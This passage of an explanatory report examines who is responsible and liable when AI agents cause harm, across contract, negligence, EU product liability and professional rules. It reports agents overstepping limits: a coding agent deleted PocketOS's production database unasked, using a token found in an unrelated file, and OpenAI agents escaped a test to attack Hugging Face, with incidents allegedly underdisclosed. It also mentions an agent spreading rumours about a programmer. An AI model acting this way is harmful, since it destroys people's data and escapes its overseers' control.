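| The person wrote poor instructions or neglected to inspect and revise | That person, who may also deserve blame |
| The instructions were sound, but the system could not represent them or did not follow them | The company that provided the system |
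| Several agents or several people in charge were involved | Left for later work |

More than one row can apply to the same harm. Baum and colleagues argue that assigning more responsibility to the provider does not necessarily leave less for the user, so each can owe a full explanation.

This reply closes the gap by requiring less than Matthias did. In the first row, the student gets an explanation, but there is still nobody to blame. An explanation may be enough for a student, but someone who has lost money also wants it back, and Baum and colleagues leave compensation to the law.

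Responsibility without fault could also make the moral crumple zone worse. An employer might tell a clerk that they are answerable for whatever an agent does, including acts nobody could have prevented. Baum and colleagues would object that the duty includes deciding whether to deploy the agent, and that a system nobody can properly oversee should stay out of use, but a clerk rarely makes that decision. The researchers recognise that an employer's rules may limit what the person in charge can tell the agent to do. However, their account covers only one such person and does not yet extend to organisations, so it gives little help in dividing responsibility between the clerk, the manager and the company.

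### PocketOS loses its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held its customers' live data. Crane, the founder, gave an account of the incident the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that a login credential didn't match.

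The agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an API token, a key that lets a program give commands to an online service, and found one in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the most recent other backup PocketOS could find was three months old.

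The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. On the Sunday, he announced that Railway had recovered the data. According to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), the recovery took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had been in touch with Crane.

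**The founder.** Crane knew that an agent might do something destructive, because his project's rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. He had created the token to manage web domains. He says he didn't know it could also delete live data and would never have stored it if he had known. He could have kept the token out of the agent's reach or kept a recent backup with another company, and as the founder he had the authority to do both. By his own account, Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Priebe (2026), in *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, an article for the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, adds that the agent's configuration didn't require a person to approve irreversible commands.

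An approval prompt might not have saved the database. The command included the word "volumeDelete", but it identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers that didn't show that the volume held live data. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers approved about six in seven clearly dangerous commands.

Railway, the hosting company, gave its account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion by API took effect at once. Railway knew about this difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee replies that deletion by API is immediate and permanent, as the documentation says. Yet Cooper, in a reply that Crane quotes, wrote that the PocketOS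 deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

Only Railway could change how its API worked, and it did so within days. Its notice *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the same 48-hour delay for deletions by API. Railway had previously let commands run immediately because its customers' automated scripts relied on that. Still, the safeguard took only days to add and protects all of Railway's customers, so it would probably have been worth adding earlier.

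Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, but conceded that the right choice was not obvious when creating a token. Both seem partly right. Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and a token limited to the staging environment should not have been able to access the live database. But these limits restrict where a token works rather than what it can do. The only option Abdelwahab listed that restricts particular kinds of action is a login system meant for outside apps. Crane may therefore have had no simple way to create a token that could only manage live domains.

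**The coding-tool maker.** Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from altering or destroying production environments. He also reports that a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025, after an agent continued despite an instruction to stop. If so, the company knew its restrictions could fail. Cursor decided which actions its tool would block by default, but it did not control PocketOS's tokens or backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), published a few days after the deletion, reported no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

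**The model developer.** Anthropic knows in general that agents go beyond their instructions, since it tested one of its products on 52 real cases of this. It decides how to train its models and whether to release them, and it could have trained Claude to be more likely to ask before deleting something. It could not have known about the token in PocketOS's files. Crane said he would write separately about how far the model was responsible.

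When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. Much of the press called this a confession. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, which includes an interview with Crane, warns against treating the agent's answer as proof of what caused the deletion and recommends the session's log instead. (ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents.) The confession also doesn't help the car rental firms, because an agent can't compensate them or lose its job.

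This case does not look like a responsibility gap. Nobody foresaw the agent's exact steps, but Crane left a powerful token within its reach, and Railway let a single command delete a volume without delay. Both made these decisions beforehand, and either could have decided differently without predicting what Cursor would do. The agent also broke an explicit rule, so the companies behind it owe an explanation too, though it is hard to say how much of the failure came from the model and how much from the tool around it. Railway is also hard to place in Baum and colleagues' scheme, since it neither built the agent nor chose to use it.

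Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions, which attributes the agent to the customer. Crane called the incident a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a backup failure. Public opinion largely sided against Crane, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") (Baba Aissa, 2026). Crane was not quite a moral crumple zone, because he controlled how PocketOS set up its agent. An employee who had started the same task after someone else left the token in the files would have been a much clearer example.

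### An AI tool or an AI employee

Calling an agent "rogue" treats it as a person who misbehaved. Some companies go further and give agents names, job titles and places on the organisation chart. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at BCG tested whether this changes how managers check an agent's work. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) describes the version of their paper published on 1 July.

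Researchers gave about 1,200 managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. Everyone received the same documents, but the researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced them, another that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and a third that they came from a human employee called Alex. They presented both ALEX-3 and Alex as the manager's direct reports.

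Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference. But among the roughly 23% whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, managers who believed an AI employee had done the work detected about 16% fewer errors than those who believed it came from an AI tool.

These managers were also more likely to ask someone else to check the work again. Wiles thinks they felt that checking was no longer their job. She compares them to a person who names their spreadsheet Steve and comes to believe Steve made the mistake. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that these managers shifted accountability from themselves to the AI. One manager told the researchers that when their organisation's agent, Kevin, gets something wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

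Asking for another review isn't always a way to avoid responsibility. Suppose a manager finds 42% of errors instead of 50%, but a colleague then finds half of the rest. Together they find 71%, more than the 50% the manager would have found alone. The second review helps only if the colleague does it and doesn't assume that the manager has already checked carefully.

There are several reasons to wait for a replication before relying on the subgroup result. Researchers who compare many subgroups will often find a difference by chance. If no real effect exists and they test ten independent subgroups at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 40% chance of at least one significant result:

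$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The subgroup was also small. Krass, describing an earlier version of the paper, reports 813 usable responses. If 23% came from companies with agents on the chart, the subgroup had about 187 managers, or roughly 62 for each label. In groups of that size, an observed effect usually has to be large to reach statistical significance, so the published figure may exaggerate the true effect.

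The effect in the subgroup could be real even though the experiment found no overall difference. If the label reduced detection by 16% for 23% of managers and did nothing to the rest, the average fall would be under 4%, which the experiment could easily have missed. But the researchers could not randomly assign which companies had agents on their charts, so even if the effect is real, working with AI "employees" might have made these managers less careful, or their companies might differ in some other way. A replication should specify this subgroup in advance and recruit far more managers from it.

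### Workers who explain decisions they don't make

The managers in the experiment could at least correct the documents, but other employees have to defend an AI system's decision to a customer without being able to change it. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a study in which Christine P. Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee interviewed 16 people working in the US, six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. All had regularly used a decision-support system at work for at least three months. These systems advised or decided, and most were probably not full agents.

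Lee, Mutlu and Lee found that the AI systems they studied played three roles. When the AI is an assistant, a professional such as a doctor makes the final decision and answers for it. When it is a manager, its schedule or allocation of work becomes the default, and employees have to justify departing from it. When it is an arbiter, it makes the decision, such as refusing a loan, and an employee has to explain it to the customer.

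The researchers call employees in this last position "explainers-of-record". One finance worker described being "the person sitting in front of the customer" when the system has made the decision. Another complained that it "kind of leaves us in the dark". These workers lacked both the knowledge and the control that would make it fair to blame them. They wanted explanations they could pass on, including how the customer could get a different result. They also wanted a way to report circumstances the system had no information about, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency.

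The interviews show how the arrangement can work, but not how common it is, because the researchers chose contrasting cases rather than a representative sample. The AI's role also varied with the industry, so arbiters may be more typical of finance than of AI in general. The researchers didn't interview the managers who bought the systems or the customers who received the decisions. Having to explain a decision is different from being punished for it, but an employee who has already defended a refusal to a customer is an obvious person to blame if the refusal turns out to be wrong.

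A larger study, cited by SmarterArticles, supports this. In a field study over several years in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić found that employers expect workers to justify and defend AI decisions that the workers did not make. When workers could not keep learning from the people to whom they explained the decisions, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer. Workers who can question the system at first may therefore gradually stop doing so.

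### One name or the whole system?

Wiles concludes from her experiment that every agent should have an owner who is held responsible if the agent does something wrong. Other experts on AI in the workplace also favor this approach, partly because without an owner, people often assume someone else is in charge. Francesca Rossi, IBM's head of responsible AI, says that only a human being can be accountable for what an AI produces (quoted in Aquino, 2026, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*).

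An international panel run by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG mostly agreed that agents can't take the place of accountable people. In September 2026, it considered the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." Of the 29 experts who responded, 72% agreed or strongly agreed, 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 10% were neutral, according to SmarterArticles. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore said that a system can be autonomous in the engineering sense without being morally or legally autonomous, and warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier to avoid responsibility. Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought that treating agents as autonomous decision makers could be fine except where the stakes are high.

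The vote leaves open who should be accountable instead. The article on the panel, by Elizabeth Renieris, David Kiron, Steven Mills and Anne Kleppe, gives two recommendations that are in tension. One is to name an accountable human for every decision, because regulators, courts and boards need someone to hold responsible. The other is to "govern the system, not the agent", so that the developers, the company that uses the agent and the people who decided what it would do also share responsibility. SmarterArticles objects that a company can name someone much more easily than it can organise shared responsibility, and that the person named may be an employee who could neither inspect the system nor stop it.

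The case for a named owner is strongest when that person can reduce the risk. A named owner personally has more to lose from a missed error, and so has more reason to check. But if they can't see the agent's records or don't understand its work, a check has almost no chance of finding the error. No penalty, however severe, makes such a check worth doing, so the company has moved the risk to an employee without reducing it.

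In the PocketOS case, holding one person responsible would have missed part of the problem. Crane was the obvious owner of the company's agent, and he could have protected the token and the backups. But he could not have added a 48-hour delay to Railway's API, a change that also protects Railway's other customers. Railway would have had little reason to add it if only Crane were held responsible. When responsibility is shared, though, each company can point to another's mistake, so someone at Railway still had to be in charge of how deletion worked.

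The two recommendations are compatible if each company names a person to answer for the decisions it makes. The person at PocketOS would answer for which credentials an agent can reach, the person at Railway for what a token can delete, and the person at Cursor for which commands run without approval. Each would have to explain their own part, even if another company had also made a mistake. Contracts and the courts would separately determine what the companies must pay.

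Ownership can be just as unclear within a company. James Cook, a senior partner at IBM whom Aquino interviewed, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent about parental leave. The agent explains the policy, calculates how much leave the employee can take, suggests a plan and submits the request. If it gets the calculation wrong, the fault might lie with human resources, IT, compliance or whoever runs the leave process. A company could make human resources responsible for the policy and IT for the agent's access, but one person still needs the authority to stop the agent while the departments work out what went wrong. If the company names a junior administrator as the owner but only IT can switch the agent off, the administrator will answer for every wrong calculation the agent makes until IT responds.

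## Who is liable under the law and professional rules

Courts treat an AI agent as a tool, so anyone who loses money because of one has to claim against a person or a company, usually under contract, negligence or product liability law. A regulator can also discipline a professional, even if nobody has lost money. The rules vary by country. Courts have decided very few cases about agents, so lawyers mostly reason from cases about chatbots and older software.

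### Contract

When the bookkeeper's agent paid a fraudster, the real supplier had a simple claim that it had delivered the goods and the company hadn't paid for them. Someone suing for breach of contract generally has to show that there was a contract, that the other side broke it and that this caused a loss, but often doesn't have to show carelessness. The supplier can therefore win without knowing that the company used an agent.

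A claim is harder to prove if the contract promises only reasonable care, as contracts for professional services often do. A client whose accountant used an agent then has to show what a careful accountant would have done with it, and there is little settled practice to cite.

An agent can also commit a company to a contract. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an electronic agent can form a contract even if no person knew the terms. If a company's purchasing agent ordered 10,000 printer cartridges instead of 100, the company would probably have to pay for them unless it could show that the seller knew, or should have known, that the order was a mistake.

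When two programs deal with each other, it is hard to establish who knew what. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a cryptocurrency exchange had cancelled trades that a customer's software made at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the software's programmer knew when he wrote it and ruled against the exchange. That approach suited a program that always responded the same way to the same conditions, but the programmer of an AI agent may have no idea what terms it will accept.

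Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that this need not stop the law from applying, because courts have always inferred or imputed intent for practical purposes instead of looking inside anyone's mind. On that view, a court could hold the company to an order that any reasonable seller would have taken seriously. A similar problem arises when a customer's agent clicks "accept" on a seller's terms. According to *Agentic AI Part II*, an overview by the US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, it is unsettled whether the customer has received notice of those terms and consented to them.

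### Negligence and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A claimant in negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a foreseeable kind of loss. An employer is usually liable for an employee's carelessness at work, so few claimants need to sue the employee personally. But an AI agent is not an employee, and the law has no standard of care for machines, so the claimant has to show that a person or company made a careless decision, such as letting the agent change bank details without confirmation.

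American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the chance of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of the loss. This closely resembles the calculation of whether checking an agent's work is worthwhile, but here $L$ is the whole loss, not just the part that the person checking would bear. If a $20,000 payment to a changed account has a 2% chance of being fraudulent, a phone call that always exposes fraud prevents an expected loss of $400. Skipping a $10 call therefore looks negligent, even if the bookkeeper personally had little to gain from making it.

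An agent's unpredictability makes causation harder to prove. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on harms caused by agents, describes long, branching and partly opaque chains of events in which the user did not choose the harmful path and the developer did not foresee it. The agent may also do the task correctly when the claimant's expert runs it again.

Foreseeability may be less of an obstacle to liability than it seems. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a misdirected payment is foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted the agent's exact steps. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as a sign of inadequate safeguards.

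Liability is harder to assign when an agent causes harm even though everyone took reasonable care. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders. If a company takes every worthwhile precaution and one payment in a thousand still goes wrong, nobody has been negligent, and the victim bears the loss unless the law provides another route to compensation.

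The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. When Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral, the airline's chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. He claimed for negligent misrepresentation. Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot Not Me* lists what the tribunal required for this claim: a duty of care, an inaccurate or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reliance on it and a resulting loss.

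In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024). It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

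The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages because Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The decision doesn't bind other courts and gives little idea of what reasonable care would have involved. Also, the chatbot only supplied information, and Moffatt made the booking himself.

Two German courts have since rejected similar defences. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing doctors as medical specialists. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that the texts used to train it contained no such claim. The court found that the company had enough control over the chatbot, because it had easily arranged for the chatbot to be reprogrammed after the complaint.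 DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the doctors as liable, but the order is against their company. The company may appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

In the other case, a court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for what chatbots on their own websites tell consumers. That may go too far for compensation cases, because the Hamm court only ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims and pay €260 in costs for the warning letter, and liability in *Moffatt* still rested on a lack of reasonable care.

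### The defence that California removed

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The California Legislature enacted this rule through AB 316, as *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

Under AB 316, the claimant still has to prove negligence or another basis for the claim, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the cheated supplier sued in California, the company couldn't defend itself by saying that the agent had decided to change the bank details. But it could argue that the supplier's own careless security let the fraudster send the email, or that the developer was partly at fault because the agent ignored a clear instruction to ask first.

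The barred defence is close to the permitted ones. A defendant can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but can argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to do what it did. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". The ban may mainly make defendants talk about their own decisions, such as what they tested and which permissions they granted.

### Product liability in the European Union

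Product liability lets an injured person claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. In the United States, it is often unclear whether software counts as a product, because the law developed around physical goods. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines products to include software, and its preamble includes software that customers use over the internet. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service from that date.

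The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as a person is entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

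These rules ease some of the problems of proof that agents create. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

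However, the directive covers only harm to individuals, and only certain kinds of it. Most losses that an agent causes in an office fall outside:

| What a defective agent does | Does the directive offer compensation? |
|---|---|
| Gives a hospital patient the wrong dose | Yes, for the injury and the losses that follow from it |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, for any material loss, because the data was private |
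| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because only individuals can claim and the data was professional |
| Sends a consumer's savings to a fraudster | No, because lost money alone is not a listed kind of damage |
| Sends a company's money to a fraudster | No, for both reasons |

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Developers of agents may try this defence, but it will be hard to use for well-known failings such as exceeding instructions, and member states may restrict it. A manufacturer normally also has a defence if the defect arose after the product was sold, unless the defect came from software or updates under the manufacturer's control.

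Under the directive, if a nurse approves the wrong dose without reading it, the developer still owes the patient full compensation, because another person's mistake does not reduce its liability. The developer might then recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. The patient's own carelessness, however, can reduce the award.

A deployer can unintentionally become a manufacturer. The definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use, so a hospital that builds its own agent on a purchased model could be liable to injured patients as the agent's manufacturer. A company that substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service could also be liable as its manufacturer.

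### The first federal appeal ruling on an agent

The most important 2026 ruling on an AI agent concerns online shopping and settles little about who is liable when an agent makes a mistake. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can find and buy goods for the user. Amazon tried to block it, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law. A district court barred Perplexity from letting the assistant into Amazon's store while the case continued, but the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order in August 2026.

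The court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, so the court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" the site with the help of a tool, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The law firm advises developers not to connect their own servers directly to the sites their agents visit. A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that runs a browser in its developer's data centre, even if the agent looks the same to the user.

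EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in the case, quotes the court's remark that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for such agents. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including negligence. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant.

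The ruling helps developers but could disadvantage their customers, because a court that treats an agent as the user's tool can more easily treat the agent's actions as the user's own. The Ninth Circuit was aware of this danger, and it rejected Amazon's theory partly because the theory might expose users to criminal liability.

### Professionals who sign the work

Professional rules avoid much of this uncertainty because they place the duty on the person who signs. A regulator generally has to show that a lawyer or auditor broke the profession's standards, not that anyone suffered a loss or that the AI was defective. Under these rules, an agent's unpredictability is a reason for the professional to check its work more carefully.

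**Lawyers.** In *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025), a barrister acting for a homeless man cited five court cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, and the High Court in London left open whether AI had produced them or she had invented them. In a second case heard alongside it, a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It found that the barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court but chose not to start proceedings, partly because she was junior.

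The judgment requires lawyers who use AI for research to check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before using them. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. Looking up a case takes a minute or two and almost always exposes an invented one, but checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer because the lawyer has to read it. The court also held that guidance alone was not enough and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical steps to ensure that lawyers comply.

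Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers must check everything they submit to a court, including every citation. But a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts doesn't always have to read them all, provided they have tested the tool on a smaller sample and found its summaries accurate. The size of the sample matters a lot, because even fifty correct summaries out of fifty are reasonably compatible with an error rate of 5.8%, or 58 wrong summaries in a set of 1,000.

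**Auditors.** Under the international standard ISA 220 (Revised), the partner in charge of an audit is responsible overall for its quality, including directing and supervising the team and reviewing its work. The standard lists automation bias as a threat to an auditor's judgement. A related standard, ISA 230, requires records that would let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the team did, what it found and how it reached its conclusions. If an agent tests 5,000 transactions and reports no exceptions, a partner who keeps only that report would not meet this requirement, because the file must also show which transactions the agent tested and how.

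Following such rules does not prove that supervision works. A June 2025 review by the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, found that the six largest audit firms did not formally measure how their automated tools affected audit quality.

Management consultants need no licence, so clients depend mainly on the contract and the firm's reputation. Deloitte Australia charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a 2025 report on the computer system used to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited nonexistent publications. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model from OpenAI, and repaid the final instalment of its fee.

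The government department said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed, which may help explain why the refund was partial. Deloitte's staff could have found the errors by opening each source and checking each quotation against it. A client can't easily tell from a finished report whether anyone did this, so its contract could require the firm to record who checked each reference.

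### How supplier contracts leave losses with the deployer

A company that compensates a customer for its agent's mistake may want to recover the money from the agent's developer, but the contract usually makes this difficult. In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic limited most of their liability to what the business customer had paid them over the previous twelve months. Anthropic's terms also made business customers responsible for deciding whether the model's output suited their purpose and whether a person should review it.

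Suppose a company pays $3,000 a year for an agent that sends $200,000 to a fraudster. Even if the company proves that the developer broke the contract, a liability cap of twelve months' fees would leave it with at least $197,000 of the loss. Contracts commonly exclude lost profits as well, and some require the customer to reimburse the developer for claims caused by how the customer used the product. Developers often promise to cover certain claims, especially for copyright infringement, but not losses from misdirected payments.

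Insurance may not cover harm caused by an AI agent. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. A deployer should therefore check whether its own policy covers its agents.

These contracts bind only the companies that sign them. A patient injured by a hospital's agent never agreed to the developer's limit, and under the EU directive no contract can limit what the manufacturer owes the patient. The directive does allow the maker of an agent to give up its right to recover money from a small software company that supplied a defective component, but the small company would remain liable to the patient.

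Large customers may be able to negotiate a higher liability limit. A small firm can do little to reduce its potential losses except restrict what the agent can do. If the firm can recover at most $3,000, it has good reason to require human approval before the agent pays out $200,000.

### Should developers bear more of the loss?

The main argument for putting more liability on developers is that they can prevent some failures more cheaply than their customers can. Suppose 10,000 companies each lose an average of $500 a year because an agent sends payments to changed bank details without asking anyone. Making the agent pause and ask first would cost the developer $1 million a year and prevent 80% of these losses, saving customers $4 million. No customer would spend much time negotiating over $500, and customers may not know which agents are safest. A developer that had to pay for the losses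 would build the pause because it would cost less than the losses it prevented.

Developers also know more than users about how their agents fail, so some writers want to protect users from liability altogether. Pearson (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, proposes shielding end users of AI from negligence claims because the technology is complex, unpredictable and fast-changing. The European think tank interface points to British law on automated vehicles, which moves responsibility from the driver towards the manufacturer or software developer as the vehicle takes over the driving.

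The comparison with cars fits the bookkeeper better than the company. A bookkeeper whose employer tells them to use an agent may have as little control as a passenger, but the company decides which accounts the agent can reach, how much it can spend and when it must ask for approval. If the developer covered the loss from every misdirected payment, the company would have less reason to make the $10 phone call that prevents an expected loss of $400.

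The main argument for leaving liability with deployers is that they know the task and its stakes, while a developer may not know that a customer uses its model to pay invoices. The victim has also usually dealt with the deployer and can easily identify it. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, much as a firm answers for the people who act on its behalf. According to an article in Lawfare, agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume, and existing negligence and product liability law needs only targeted changes.

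The two arguments concern different precautions, so neither requires one party to pay for everything. The most workable arrangement is probably for the deployer to compensate the victim first and then recover a share from the developer if only the developer could have prevented the failure. AB 316 is compatible with this arrangement because it allows evidence of other people's fault. But the twelve-month limits in supplier contracts can reduce the developer's share to almost nothing, however much it was at fault.

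There are also alternatives to suing. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with immunity for companies that accept outside audits and disclose information, and with compensation funds that pay victims without establishing fault. A fund would help the victim of an accident that reasonable care couldn't have prevented, but it would do little to encourage care unless companies with worse records paid more into it.

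### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in a case that could show how far a developer's responsibility extends. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights the public shares. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

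Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to its published investigations and stronger safeguards. The reply could work against OpenAI, because a problem that every major lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable.

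The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total just $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted each person who was misled as a violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates, which probably matters more to the company.

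Even a clear victory for California would leave much of the dispute between developers and deployers unresolved. OpenAI both built and ran these agents, so there was no customer to share the blame. California's claims also differ from those of a business seeking compensation for a bad payment. A ruling on what a developer should have foreseen could still help such a business, especially if the trial revealed what OpenAI knew about its agents' behaviour.

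### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, compares AI agents to dogs and their wild relatives because the law has long dealt with harm done by animals that act on their own. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), he sorts agents by how dangerous they are and whether somebody owns and controls them. Air Canada's chatbot was a Pomeranian, fairly harmless and with an obvious owner. A military AI system is a pit bull, dangerous but owned. An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code was a fox, with no clear owner but limited power to do harm. A wolf would be an ownerless agent that can empty people's cryptocurrency wallets.

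Weinstock suggests different rules for different kinds of agent but does not set a standard of liability for each. The traditional common law on animals offers a model. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Analogues* explains that someone who keeps a dangerous wild animal is strictly liable for any harm it does, even if it had always been tame. A pet's owner is traditionally liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was dangerous, although many places now have stricter rules for dog bites. Similarly, a company might be strictly liable for an agent that can move large sums of money, but liable only for carelessness with one that just drafts newsletters. Strict liability would help the victim of an accident that no one could reasonably have prevented, and would give companies a reason to limit an agent's permissions.

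The analogy leaves out the developer, who designs an agent and changes its behaviour with an update every few months. It also fails for Weinstock's own wolves, because strict liability falls on the keeper and so doesn't help the victim of an agent that has no keeper.

For that reason, identifying an agent's owner may matter more than grading how dangerous the agent is. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could refuse entry to any agent that doesn't carry its owner's identity, as a dog does on its collar. Most agents in professional work already have an obvious owner, but with this identification, a supplier that receives a strange order from an unfamiliar agent would know whom to call or sue.

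## What regulation requires of human oversight, and whether it works

Liability law mostly applies after harm is done. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, tries to prevent some of that harm by requiring human oversight of AI systems in uses that lawmakers consider high-risk. Article 14 covers what such a system must let a person do, and Article 26 what the deployer must do. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market, usually the developer, its provider.

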